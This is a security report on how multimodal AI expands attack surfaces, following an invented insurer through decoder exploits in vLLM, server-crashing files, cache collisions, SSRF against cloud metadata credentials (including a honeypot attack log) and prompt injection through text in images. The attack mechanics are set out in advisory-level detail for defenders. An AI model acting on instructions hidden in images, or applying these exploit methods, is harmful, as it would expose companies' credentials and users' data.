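# Security risks that multimodal AI adds to cloud, data, IoT and enterprise systems

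## What changes in a company's systems when its AI reads images, sound and video?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in more than one kind of input, such as text, images, sound or video. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all use such models (Papaioannou and Doudali, *Rocks, Pebbles and Sand*, 2026). The most studied kind is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Companies now also use multimodal models on their own scanned forms, product photos, recorded phone calls and camera footage. To do so, they connect the models to cloud servers, document stores and business software.

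Each connection gives an attacker somewhere to start. *Attack surface*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The trust boundary, an idea from ordinary software security, also matters here. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data that the program assumes to be trustworthy on the other. Checks at the line let data cross safely. The weakness in the entry arises when a program mixes both kinds of data in one structure, because programmers then lose track of which data has been checked.

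Many of the threats to a text-only chatbot also apply to a multimodal system. Images, sound and video add to the attack surface at particular places, which are easiest to find by following one file from the moment it arrives.

### An invented insurer

This example uses a fictional motor insurer, built from parts that real systems use. Drivers file claims through an app, where they upload photos of the damage or paste a link to them, and add dashcam clips. The call centre records phone calls, and garages email repair estimates with photos. A multimodal model reads all of this material.

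The insurer hosts that model on an inference server, the software and machine that run a trained model and answer requests to it. The server is in a rented cloud and also receives requests from partner garages. Past claims are stored in a searchable index so staff and the model can look up similar damage. The insurer has also built an agent, a model that can act through tools, for example by sending email, running code or making payments. This agent can look up a policy, search old claims, write to the customer and approve a payment.

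### From upload to answer

Suppose a driver photographs a dented door and types a question about what the insurer will pay. The server splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary that gives a list of numbers for it. In a text-only system, those are the only steps before the input reaches the model, but the photo needs more processing.

Images and video first have to reach the model, which can require a download. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, developers can send an image as data inside the request, as a link, or as the ID of a previously uploaded file. Google also lets developers give its Gemini models a link to a public YouTube video. If a request contains a link, vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, downloads the file itself, by default allowing five seconds for an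 image and thirty for a video. Because a link can also point into the company's internal network, vLLM's documentation, *Multimodal Inputs*, advises operators to restrict which domains the server may contact. Answering a typed question requires no outgoing connection unless the operator has added a browsing tool.

The server then has to open the file with a media decoder, the code that turns a compressed image, audio or video file into raw pixels or samples. Claude accepts four image formats and Gemini nine video formats, and each format has its own rules for unpacking. Decoding also takes a lot of computing. *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the production system behind models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, in which several processes download and decode images in parallel and several video decoders each take a share of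 the frames. Splitting up the video decoding cut the time for a one-hour video from 156 seconds to 23. All of this code runs on bytes chosen by the file's sender, whereas plain text needs hardly any decoding.

The next step shrinks the picture. Anthropic's newer models accept at most 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 visual tokens, each covering a block of 28 × 28 pixels. A photo of 3840 × 2160 pixels becomes 2576 × 1449, which makes 92 × 52 = 4,784 blocks and keeps less than half of the original pixels. On the older models the same photo shrinks to 1456 × 819, about one pixel in seven. The token limit can also shrink a picture that looks small enough. In Anthropic's example for the older models' lower limit, a scanned A4 page of 1075 × 1520 pixels shrinks to 924 × 1307. If the insurer scans a garage's estimate, the model may work from a smaller page than the one the clerk has on screen.

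Sound and video lose more than still images when they are converted for a model. By default, Gemini keeps one frame per second, so it receives only 40 of the 1,200 frames in a 40-second dashcam clip shot at 30 frames per second. Some newer Gemini models also have an agentic mode, in which the model selects which parts of the video, sound or transcript to load. For many speech models, vLLM averages stereo recordings into one channel, which would merge the caller and the employee if the call centre records them separately. It also replaces the transparent parts of an image with white unless the operator chooses another colour. Claude uses only the first frame of an animated GIF and receives none of a photo's metadata, such as when and where it was taken. These conversions are sensible and mostly save money, but they mean that the model's input differs from the original file an employee opens.

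What remains goes to an encoder, a separate neural network that turns it into numbers. *Rocks, Pebbles and Sand* and *EAServe* (2026), two papers on running such models efficiently, give much the same account. An image encoder such as CLIP or an audio encoder such as Whisper produces lists of numbers, and a small connector network converts these into the form that the language model expects. The language model then processes them in one sequence with the numbers for the typed text and writes its answer token by token. (Engineers call this writing phase "decode" too; it has nothing to do with opening files.)

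Media also take up far more memory than text. When Papaioannou and Doudali ran requests one at a time, text took between about 10 and 10,000 tokens of memory, images 1,000 to 10,000, and videos often 10,000 to 100,000 or more. The first word of the answer usually came within a tenth of a second for text and after one to ten seconds for video. If the server handles requests in order of arrival, a short text question can get stuck behind another user's video.

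That single sequence matters most for security because it combines the insurer's instructions, the customer's question and the encoder's output from the photo. This is close to the mixture of trusted and untrusted data in MITRE's entry, except that here the product works by mixing them. Prompt injection exploits this mixture. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines it as causing a model or application to treat content under an attacker's control as instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a search result, so the attacker needs no access to the model.

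A successful prompt injection against a text-only chatbot with no tools produces a bad answer on a screen, but the insurer's agent can turn the model's output into a payment. According to *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the security nonprofit OWASP, the severity of an attack depends largely on the business context and on how much agency the builders gave the model. OWASP raised "excessive agency" to third place in its 2026 ranking of risks for language-model applications because applications now give models more tools, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

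### The second route: records indexed for search

The insurer's files also reach the model by a route that involves no request from a customer. To make old claims searchable, the company runs them through an embedding model. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text, image or sound, so that similar items get similar numbers. Google's current model of this kind puts text, images, video and audio into one shared space. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, explain how. The network produces one list of numbers for each token of the input, averages them all, and converts the average into a single list of 3,072 numbers. Training pushes matching items together and mismatched ones apart, with cosine similarity as the measure:

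sim(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A typed query about a dented rear door should therefore be close to photos of dented rear doors, even if the photos have no captions.

A vector database stores the embeddings and finds the ones nearest to a query. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software then fetches the nearest documents or images and gives them to the model along with the question. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this process as a managed service and has extended it to images, audio and video (*Multimodal retrieval for Bedrock Knowledge Bases now generally available*, 2025).

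AWS's *Build a knowledge base for multimodal content* describes how a company can make media such as customer support calls searchable. The service takes files from the company's cloud storage and sorts them by file extension, which whoever named the file could choose freely. It then either embeds the media directly or first converts them to text by transcribing speech, summarising video scenes and reading the words in images. It stores the embeddings in a vector database with a reference to the original file and, for sound and video, timestamps. The customer can also have the service copy the originals to a separate store, so that they stay available even after someone deletes the source.

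Once a driver's photo of a door is in the archive, it can be used months later as evidence in someone else's claim, when nobody may remember that a stranger supplied it.

### Who might attack

Four people could do the insurer harm in this way, and they start from very different positions.

- A customer sends files and questions directly, sees the answers and can try again. Natanzi and Tang call this the black-box prompt user, someone who sees a model's outputs but not its hidden instructions or its weights. The obvious case is a claimant who wants more money than the damage justifies.
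- An outsider never contacts the model, which merely reads something the outsider made. It could be a garage's estimate, or the lettering on a van that happens to drive through a dashcam clip.
- Another user of the same server, such as one of the partner garages, shares its machinery with the insurer. vLLM normally recognises an image it has already processed and reuses the work in later requests. A user can even leave the image out and send only the ID under which the server cached it, so an operator with several clients has to make sure that one of them cannot profit from guessing another's IDs.
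- Someone who gets hold of stored data needs no model at all. An employee with access to the vector database would do, or a thief with a backup of it.

These roles can overlap, since a claimant who plants a photo this year can be the outsider in a claim next year. Natanzi and Tang's list of seven attackers also includes people who tamper with training data or model files before a company installs them. These people threaten text-only models in much the same way.

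### Where the added risk comes from

Reading images, sound and video adds three kinds of exposure: more code that handles untrusted files, more channels that can carry instructions, and new copies of data in the form of embeddings.

The code that handles media is the most familiar problem, since any website that accepts photo uploads has a version of it. An inference server, however, runs that code alongside costly hardware, other users' requests and, according to vLLM's own warning, sometimes an internal network that the server can reach without restriction. Some vendors now leave media input off by default. NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* describes serving software that rejects all images, sound and video unless the operator sets a flag at startup, to prevent unintended processing of data from untrusted sources.

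Models that can interpret images, sound and video can receive instructions through more channels. OpenAI's *Images and vision* states that its models can understand text in images. If a customer uploads a photo of a car with a handwritten note on the dashboard, the model may therefore read the note, and a filter that checks only typed input will miss it. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that signals that look harmless individually can trigger harmful behaviour in combination, and that defenders can no longer presume which type of input is malicious. How well such attacks work in practice needs testing and may differ considerably between models.

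Embeddings are the least visible addition. Companies that search only text make them too, but multimodal search extends the practice to faces, number plates and voices in files that were hard to search before. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* lists leaks between users who share a vector database and embedding inversion, the recovery of original content from its embedding. When the insurer deletes a call recording, it also has to find and delete the transcript, the embeddings and any backup copies. The embeddings are small enough to overlook. At four bytes per number, an embedding of 3,072 numbers takes about 12 kilobytes, so the embeddings of a million claim photos fit on a memory stick.

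## What can go wrong when a model server opens an image or video file?

Before an insurer's model can process a claimant's dashcam clip, a media decoder has to unpack the file. If the decoder has a serious flaw, an attack through the file can succeed before the model receives any tokens, so instructions to the model and filters on its answers don't prevent it.

### Why attackers have always liked decoders

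A video file contains sizes, tables and rules for rebuilding one frame from another, and the decoder has to rely on many of these numbers as the file supplies them. Most decoders are written in C or C++ for speed, and these languages do not by default check that a program stays inside the memory it has reserved. If a file contains more data than it declares, a decoder that does not check for the mismatch writes the excess over whatever comes next in memory. FFmpeg, the open-source collection that much of the world's video software relies on, handles hundreds of formats, including some that hardly anyone uses now. Attackers can choose which format to send, so the weakest code in the collection matters more than the average.

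Software that opens images and videos has exposed phones, websites and browsers to attack before. In July 2015 the security firm Zimperium announced that its researcher Joshua Drake had found several flaws in Stagefright, the library Android phones used to play media. An attacker could send a malicious video as a multimedia message, and some phones would process it before the owner looked at it. ImageTragick, disclosed in May 2016, was a flaw in ImageMagick, a program many websites used to resize uploaded pictures. ImageMagick passed text from the file to the operating system's command line without filtering it properly, so a file posing as a picture could run commands on the web server without exploiting a memory error. In September 2023 Google patched its Chrome browser against a flaw in libwebp, the library that opens WebP images, after attackers had begun to exploit it. Firefox and many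 desktop programs contained their own copies of libwebp, so each maker had to ship its own update.

### One link to a video

A similar case has now occurred in an inference server. CVE-2026-22778 (a CVE number identifies a known flaw in a public register) let an outsider take over a vLLM server by sending it a link to a video. The attack depended on two separate mistakes. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, dates from 2 February 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, gives the fullest account and rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10.

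One was an error message that revealed a memory address. Operating systems use address space layout randomisation, which loads the parts of a program at random addresses each time it starts, so an attacker who corrupts memory still doesn't know where anything useful is. When a user sent vLLM an image that it could not open, the image library PIL produced an error message containing the memory address of the object that held the file, and vLLM returned the message to the user. From that address, an attacker could estimate where other parts of the program were, which cut the number of possibilities from about 4 billion to about 8 (from 32 bits of uncertainty to 3). Such messages help programmers during testing and look harmless in production.

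The other mistake was in the video decoder. vLLM hands videos to OpenCV, an image-processing library, which brings along its own copy of FFmpeg. Video formats commonly store brightness at full resolution and colour at half the width and half the height, because people notice colour detail less. For a small frame of 150 × 64 pixels, at one byte per value, the two need very different amounts of space:

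brightness: 150 × 64 = 9,600 bytes

one colour channel: 75 × 32 = 2,400 bytes

A malformed file could make the decoder write brightness data into the space for a colour channel. When 9,600 bytes went into a space of 2,400, the other 7,200 spilled into neighbouring memory. For a frame of width W and height H, the overrun is W·H − (W/2)(H/2) = ¾·W·H bytes, so whoever made the file could control how far the data spilled by choosing the frame's dimensions.

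That neighbouring memory can also hold the addresses of routines that the program will call later. An attacker who changes one of these can send the program to code of the attacker's choosing, using the leaked address to work out where that code is. The server then carries out the attacker's commands with all its own rights. At the insurer, those rights would include access to the partner garages' requests and any passwords stored on the machine.

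The flaw affected 18 releases of vLLM, from version 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1. Only servers running a video model were exposed. vLLM does not require an API key, the secret string that a client sends to show that it may use a service, unless the operator sets one up. Even on servers that required a key, according to OSV, one of the two routes for video requests processed the file before checking the key, so someone without a key could still reach the decoder.

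Red Hat, which sells several AI products that use vLLM, rated the flaw "critical" rather than "important" in *CVE-2026-22778* because the attacker needs no login and no employee has to click on anything. It offered no workaround that met its own standards for ease of use and stability. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* advised operators who could not update to switch off video. OX, which sells security software, based that title on vLLM's more than 3 million downloads a month. Downloads are a poor guide to exposure, because one company's automated builds can fetch the package many times a day and servers without a video model were safe. The number of servers an outsider could have taken over is unknown. The advisories describe a working method of attack but report no actual break-in.

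vLLM's developers made two repairs. They stripped addresses from the error messages, and they moved to a newer OpenCV. The second came late, because the decoder flaw was already public. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) has a publication date of 9 September 2025, 146 days before the vLLM entry appeared. By late October Ubuntu had a fix for its 24.04 release, but it had decided that the repair was too intrusive for three older ones. A diligent vLLM operator who installed every Ubuntu update would have gained nothing from it anyway. The vulnerable FFmpeg sat inside the OpenCV package, and system updates do not touch copies of that kind. This is the libwebp problem again, now on machines with some of the most expensive hardware a company rents.

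I think the modest lesson for the insurer is that nothing about this attack was specific to AI except where it happened. A web developer in 2016 would have recognised every step. But the people who install inference servers are often machine-learning engineers who choose a version for its speed and the models it supports, and they can easily forget a decoder three layers down in the software.

### Files that use up the server

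Crashing a server can be much easier than taking it over. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-143* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM versions from 0.6.4 to before 0.12.0 that affected the Idefics3 family of vision models. A crafted 1 × 1 pixel image caused a dimension mismatch in the model and stopped the whole server, so all users lost service.

Other files do damage because they are compressed and expand into a very large amount of data when opened, as in the old "zip bomb". vLLM's transcription service limited the size of an uploaded audio file but not the size of the decoded sound. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026) reports a test in which a 25 MB file took up about 14.9 GB of memory once unpacked, roughly 600 times as much. The insurer's call centre could have the same problem without an attack if someone uploaded a day-long recording by mistake.

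OSV's *CVE-2026-34755* describes a gap in vLLM's limit on video frames, which is 32 by default. The limit applied to videos sent as ordinary files but not to frames sent one by one inside the request, so one request with thousands of frames could exhaust the server's memory. vLLM fixed this in version 0.19.0. The API key in the video attack failed similarly, because the server checked it on one route but not on a neighbouring one. Media input creates more such routes, because the same picture can reach a server in several ways.

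An attacker can slow a server down without exploiting a bug, because even legitimate media requests take a lot of processing. Papaioannou and Doudali measured the time to the first word of a response. It was mostly under a second for images and far longer for videos, but some requests of both kinds took much longer than the rest. If a server prepared videos one at a time and each took ten seconds, six videos a minute would keep it fully occupied. Real servers overlap some of this work, so they can handle more, but still far fewer than an attacker can send.

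One remedy is to give image encoding its own graphics processors (GPUs), so that videos delay other work less. On a machine with four GPUs, Papaioannou and Doudali found that this left 60 to 70 percent of the capacity idle and helped only some models. Compared with the divided system, ordinary vLLM had about 50 percent higher latency for a model with a slow encoder, but about 50 percent lower latency for one whose encoder took hardly any time. Their own scheduler estimates the resources each request will need and sorts it into one of three queues. Light requests go first, but a request's priority rises as it waits, so videos eventually run. This shortened the wait for the first word by up to 9.3 times compared with the divided systems. They designed the scheduler for ordinary traffic and did not test it against someone trying to manipulate the estimates.

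### One client against eight

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, searched for faults that appear only when several users share a server. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of varied inputs and watching for faults. Most fuzzers vary the content of one file or request, but their tool, GRIEF, varies which requests arrive, how closely they follow one another, and which ones a client cancels halfway. It replays anything suspicious under controlled conditions to rule out random noise. The team ran it for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, another open-source inference server, and counted 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers had confirmed 10. (The paper's breakdown by type adds up to only 13.) The tests all used text models, but they still matter to the insurer because a multimodal model on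 vLLM or SGLang shares its scheduler and much of its memory management with the text models.

In the most striking result, a single client nearly stopped a server from answering eight others. The eight were sending ordinary requests, and their median wait for the first word was 12.1 milliseconds. A ninth client then sent one particular kind of valid request for 47 minutes, never more than one at a time. During that period, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first word, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. After those 16, none did until the ninth client stopped, when the median returned to 12.2 milliseconds. The server reported no error.

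A limit on requests per client would not have stopped this attack, since the attacker had only one request open. Zhao and colleagues traced the delay to the central loop that drives all the server's work, which the operating system kept pausing while the GPU sat idle between jobs. The scheduler cannot schedule anything while the loop is paused, so smarter queueing inside the server would not have helped either.

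GRIEF also found a way to crash SGLang within about two minutes. The server was running a base model with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt one model to different customers or tasks. A burst of 53 events, each acceptable on its own, left the scheduler with a wrong record of which adapters were loaded, and the process shut itself down. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the log showed normal answers until the end. An operator who reads only the log would probably blame the wrong customer.

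### Mixing up two users' images

To reuse its work when an image is sent again, a server computes a fingerprint of each image and compares it with the fingerprints of images it has already processed. If two different images had the same fingerprint, the server would treat them as the same image.

OSV's *GHSA-c65p-x677-fgj6* (2025), also known as CVE-2025-46722, describes how this could happen in vLLM from 0.7.0 to before 0.9.0. The fingerprint covered the raw pixel values but not the width and height, so a 30 × 100 image and a 100 × 30 image had the same fingerprint if their pixel values came in the same order, even though the pictures look quite different. Images that store their colours in a separate palette had a similar weakness, because the fingerprint left out the palette. The severity score of 4.2 out of 10 seems fair, because an attacker would have to know the exact pixels of a stranger's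 photo to collide with it. Building both images is more practical but gives the attacker much less.

A flaw in LMCache, an add-on that stores a model's intermediate work for reuse, needed no such knowledge. According to the bug report VulDB's *LMCache 729ff73 Cache poisoning*, the software cut each image's fingerprint down to 16 bits, which leaves N = 65,536 possible values. The expected number of images before two of them match is about

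√(πN/2) = √(1.571 × 65,536) ≈ 321

and the submitter's own runs hit the first match after about 260 on average. Suppose the cache held 10,000 of the insurer's claim photos. A new photo would then match one of them about one time in seven. If the surrounding text also matched, as it may when every request opens with the same company instructions, the model could answer from the wrong car. The submitter proposed 64-bit fingerprints, with which the first match would be expected only after some 5 billion images.

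The submitter rated this flaw 7.4, while the official record, OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026), rates it 1.1 and treats it as a local attack. The report's test was a short script that compared fingerprints, and it did not show a live server giving a wrong answer. The low score may still mislead operators, because severity scores measure what an attacker can do, and two claim photos can have the same fingerprint without an attack.

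Whether one user's request can corrupt another's answer in vLLM itself is in dispute. Zhao and colleagues ran school arithmetic problems alongside a request that GRIEF had found. For one problem, whose correct answer is 87 baby outfits, the model answered 87 in all ten runs when the problem ran alone on the server, and 63 in all ten runs alongside the triggering request. The reasoning behind the wrong answer was fluent but left out 24 outfits. A harmless request run alongside the problem did not have this effect. However, the attacker could not control the error, as three unrelated trigger texts produced exactly the same wrong output.

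The team reads this as stale data leaking from a shared cache. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), the public record of the fault, has been marked "disputed" since an August 2026 update. The proposed patch did not fix the fault, and a third party suggested that harmless rounding differences were the cause. vLLM groups requests that arrive together, and the size of the group changes which low-level routines do the arithmetic. This can cause tiny rounding differences that tip a model towards another word. The identical wrong outputs fit this explanation as well as they fit a leak, since the size of the group would not depend on what the trigger text said. However, GRIEF's replay check counts against it, because the check is meant to discard cases where two words were nearly tied. An operator can repeat the test with the vLLM setting that makes results independent of grouping, and if the wrong answers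 persist, rounding is not the cause.

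## How can a link in a request expose the cloud network behind the model?

When a claimant submits a link instead of uploading a photo, the insurer's inference server downloads the file from that link. The claimant therefore chooses which address a machine inside the company's cloud contacts, and that address may not lead to a photo.

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making a server fetch an address that the attacker chooses but cannot reach directly. Databases, caches and administration pages on company networks often have private addresses that do not work from the internet, and some accept connections only from the machine they run on, so the people who set them up often skip the password. Websites that import pictures from links had this problem long before anyone connected models to them.

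### The address that hands out credentials

The most important internal address is 169.254.169.254, where every machine rented from AWS can contact a metadata service meant to be reachable only from the machine itself. A program that reads files from company storage has to prove its identity, and developers used to write permanent passwords into the code or copy them over by hand. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that the metadata service removed that need. The service supplies temporary credentials for the role, or set of permissions, that the company has attached to the machine, such as permission to read the claims archive.

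In the original version, IMDSv1, a program gets these credentials without a password by sending a GET request, the kind a browser sends to load a page. The service cannot distinguish requests that are part of the program's normal work from those caused by a stranger's link.

### Eight minutes on a decoy server

LMDeploy, an inference server from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had this flaw (CVE-2026-33626). According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2607* (2026), its image loader fetched any address that began with "http", without checking where it led. By default, the server also accepted connections on all its network interfaces and required no API key. Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found the flaw, which affected every version before 0.12.3.

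Orca's published test called the image loader with the address of a listening program on the same computer, and the listener received the request. This shows that the loader would contact an internal address. The test did not show credentials being returned to an attacker, which is less certain because the metadata service replies in text and an image loader expects a picture. An attacker who gets only error messages can still work out which services are running, but needs another leak to read their contents.

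Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) records a real attempted attack. Sysdig sells cloud security software and runs decoy servers, known as honeypots, to observe attackers. It set up a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy shortly after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page on 21 April 2026. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after publication, and the session of ten requests lasted about eight and a half minutes.

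| Time (UTC) | Request | What it could tell the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 03:35:22 | Image link to the metadata service's credentials page | The credentials of the machine's role |
| 03:37:45 | Image link to the usual port of Redis, a cache | Whether a cache is running |
| 03:41:07 | Image link to an outside site that logs its visitors | Whether the server can reach the internet |
| Up to 03:41:58 | Three requests without a link: the home page, the list of the server's functions, and a message to a second model | What else the server offers |
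| 03:42:35 | Command to disconnect another machine in the cluster, with no machine named | Whether administration commands work without a password |
| 03:43:17 | Image link to local port 8080 | Whether there is an administration page |
| 03:43:36 | Image link to the usual port of MySQL, a database | Whether a database is running |
| 03:43:53 | Image link to local port 80 | Whether there is a web server |

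Six of the ten requests used the image link, and none of the six links pointed to an image. Sysdig suggests that the attacker switched models because some models refuse suspicious inputs, but this seems doubtful. The server fetches a link before the model receives anything, so a refusal would come too late to prevent the request. Also, the one message that Sysdig lists for the second model contained no link.

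A decoy is good evidence of an attacker's method because it has no ordinary traffic to confuse the record. This one shows that at least one person knew which addresses to try on a model server, and tried the credentials first. Sysdig found no public attack code at the time, so the attacker probably worked from the advisory, which named the file, the parameter and the missing check. The 12-hour figure depends on when you start counting, because LMDeploy's developers had published the advisory in their own repository on 18 April, three and a half days before the attack.

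The decoy cannot show whether the same person attacked real companies, how many vulnerable servers were within reach, or what the attacker would have done with working credentials. The session came from a single address in Hong Kong, which may have been a proxy. Sysdig noted that the flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, but it published its account on the day of the attack, so the absence is weak evidence either way. LMDeploy has only about a tenth of vLLM's following on GitHub, and the attack on it suggests that obscurity gives an operator little protection.

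### How vLLM's check failed

vLLM had the same weakness earlier and needed several attempts to close it. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) describes the original flaw, CVE-2025-6242, in versions from 0.5.0 to before 0.11.0. The code limited which local files a link could open but put no adequate limit on which network hosts it could contact.

An attacker could have done damage without receiving any data back. OSV's example is llm-d, software that manages a cluster of vLLM machines. A link could make vLLM contact an internal management address and report a false figure for the memory in use, and the cluster might then add unneeded machines or even shut down. Filtering these requests in the cluster would be difficult because llm-d cannot easily distinguish vLLM's own requests from those triggered by a user's link.

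The developers added a setting that lets the operator list the domains media may come from. According to vLLM's *Security* guide, a server remains open to links of this kind if the operator never fills in the list. An API key also gives less protection than it appears to, since the same guide lists a route, built for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service, that gives access to the model without the key.

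In January 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-24779* described a way around vLLM's list of permitted domains. vLLM used one Python library to extract the host name from an address and check it against the list, then passed the original address to a second library, which parsed it again and made the connection. The two libraries follow different standards and treat a backslash differently, so an attacker could write an address in which the check found a permitted host but the download went to an internal one. Version 0.14.1, which also closed the video-decoder hole, included a fix.

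That repair lasted until March. The developers had changed the check to use a different library, but one of vLLM's two download functions used a third, as OSV's *GHSA-v359-jj2v-j536* (2026) explains. A web address can include a user name before the host, separated by an @ sign. When a backslash came just before the @ sign, the check treated everything after the permitted domain as a path on that site, but the download function treated the permitted domain as a user name and connected to the host after the @ sign. Version 0.17.0 fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-25960. The batch runner, which processes files of queued requests, had a download function with no check at all until version 0.19.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34753*.

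A safer design parses the URL once and connects to the same host that passed the check. An allowed site can still redirect the request elsewhere, so vLLM's guide suggests turning redirects off.

The fix proposed in the LMDeploy advisory has gaps. It looks up the host name's IP address and rejects addresses in five private ranges, but the download then looks the name up again, and an attacker who controls the domain can return a different address the second time. The check also looks up only IPv4 addresses, while some AWS machines offer the metadata service at an IPv6 address as well.

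### The Capital One precedent

The best-known theft of this kind hit the US bank Capital One in 2019. Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, built a tool that scanned AWS for badly configured accounts and used it to copy data from more than 30 organisations (U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*). The data stolen from Capital One covered more than 100 million US customers. The bank paid an $80 million fine and $190 million to settle customers' lawsuits. A jury convicted Thompson of seven federal crimes in June 2022.

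The weak point was a web application firewall, a filter that inspects traffic on its way to a website. *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (Krebs on Security, 2019) describes how Thompson got the misconfigured firewall to relay requests to the metadata service. The service returned credentials for the firewall's role, which had far more access to the bank's stored data than a firewall needs. According to the FBI's complaint, quoted by the Cloud Security Alliance, the file that exposed her held three commands and a list of more than 700 storage folders.

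Amazon and two senators disagreed over how much SSRF was to blame. Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, pointing out that Google had required protection against such attacks since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017. AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, had already told Wyden in a letter that August that SSRF "was not the primary factor", according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. He blamed the firewall's configuration and permissions that were "likely broader than intended", and argued that someone already past the firewall had other ways to reach the data.

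Schmidt's point about permissions applies even more strongly to model servers. According to Sysdig, machines that run vision models typically have broad roles covering stored models and training data, and often have access to other cloud accounts. Model servers are also harder to protect because those that accept image links are designed to fetch links from strangers, whereas Capital One's firewall had no reason to relay those requests, so correcting its configuration removed no needed function.

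### What the session token stops

AWS released a second version of the metadata service, IMDSv2, in late 2019. AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* sets out the procedure:

1. A program opens a session with a PUT request, a kind that web services use for storing data and browsers seldom send. A header, an extra labelled line in the request, states how long the session should last, from one second to six hours.
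2. The service returns a secret token. It refuses if the request carries the X-Forwarded-For header, which relaying servers normally add to identify the original sender.
3. The program attaches the token to each later GET request. If the operator has made tokens compulsory, a request without a valid one gets an error.
4. The token works only on the machine where the session began. By default the packet that delivers it also has a limit of one network hop, so a machine that has accidentally become a router discards the packet instead of forwarding it.

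An image link lets the attacker control only the address of a request. The loader always sends a GET request, so it never obtains the token that IMDSv2 needs, and a link cannot add the header that would carry one. The first request in Sysdig's log would have failed on any machine that enforced IMDSv2. Sysdig calls requiring IMDSv2 the control with the best return for the effort, and it did not have to be adapted for AI.

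AWS says that the scheme stops the "vast majority" of SSRF flaws. Its analysis found many flaws that also let the attacker set headers. A flaw that gave control over both the headers and the type of request could get through. A more common gap is that the old version still works wherever customers allow it. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* describes a setting that makes the token optional, so both versions work. Amazon Linux 2023 requires the new version by default, but companies also run older machines and other operating systems. The Hacker News' *Chainlit AI Framework Flaws Enable Data Theft via File Read and SSRF* (2026) reports SSRF flaws in Chainlit, a popular toolkit for building chatbots, and in a Microsoft server that converts documents for AI tools. In both cases, attackers could reach AWS credentials through IMDSv1.

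### What limits on outbound traffic add

An inference server has little need to open outbound connections. Sysdig recommends letting it reach only its model storage and log destination. On AWS, the usual tool for this is a security group, a virtual firewall around a machine, but its default outbound rule allows all traffic. If the permitted services' IP addresses change, AWS's *Restricting a VPC’s outbound traffic* advises filtering by host name instead. These rules would have blocked the decoy attacker's call to the outside logging site, and they keep a malicious link from reaching databases on other machines.

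According to AWS, security groups do not filter traffic to the metadata service, so they do not protect the credentials it provides. A firewall on the machine itself can protect them by letting only chosen user accounts contact the service, as AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* shows. On Linux, these rules are lost at the next restart unless someone makes them permanent.

Of the six image links in Sysdig's log, compulsory tokens would have stopped one and outbound rules another. The other four pointed to ports on the server's own machine, so their traffic would never have crossed the network where a security group applies. Only a sound address check in the inference server, a local firewall rule, or a password on the cache and the database would have helped against those four.

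Neither remedy gives much protection against an attacker who can run code on the machine, as the video flaw in vLLM allowed. That code can send a PUT request and get a token like any legitimate program. Containers, the sealed packages in which many companies run their software, can weaken the protection even without a break-in. A limit of one hop can cut them off from the metadata service, so Amazon Linux 2023 sets the limit to two (AWS's *IMDSv2*). vLLM's guide warns that its optional demonstration tool for running model-written code uses a container without network isolation by default, so the code may be able to reach the metadata service.

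A list of permitted domains is awkward for the insurer because drivers keep their photos on many different sites. The insurer could accept only uploads, which removes this route but adds a step for some drivers. If it wants to keep links, it could download the pictures on a separate machine that has no cloud role attached and no access to the internal network, then pass the files to the model.

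## How can a picture or a recording give instructions that people do not notice?

Suppose the insurer has followed all the advice so far, so its decoder is up to date, a separate machine downloads the claimants' photos, and every file that reaches the model is a valid picture. The content of a picture can still carry an instruction, and attackers can put one there in four ways. These range in difficulty from a method that needs only a marker pen to one that needs a copy of the model or of a very similar one.

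### Writing in the picture

Developers want vision-language models to read text in pictures, and the insurer needs that ability to process scanned repair estimates. The model therefore receives words in a photo as part of the same input sequence as the typed question. Markers show where the image begins and ends, but they do not stop the model from acting on words inside it.

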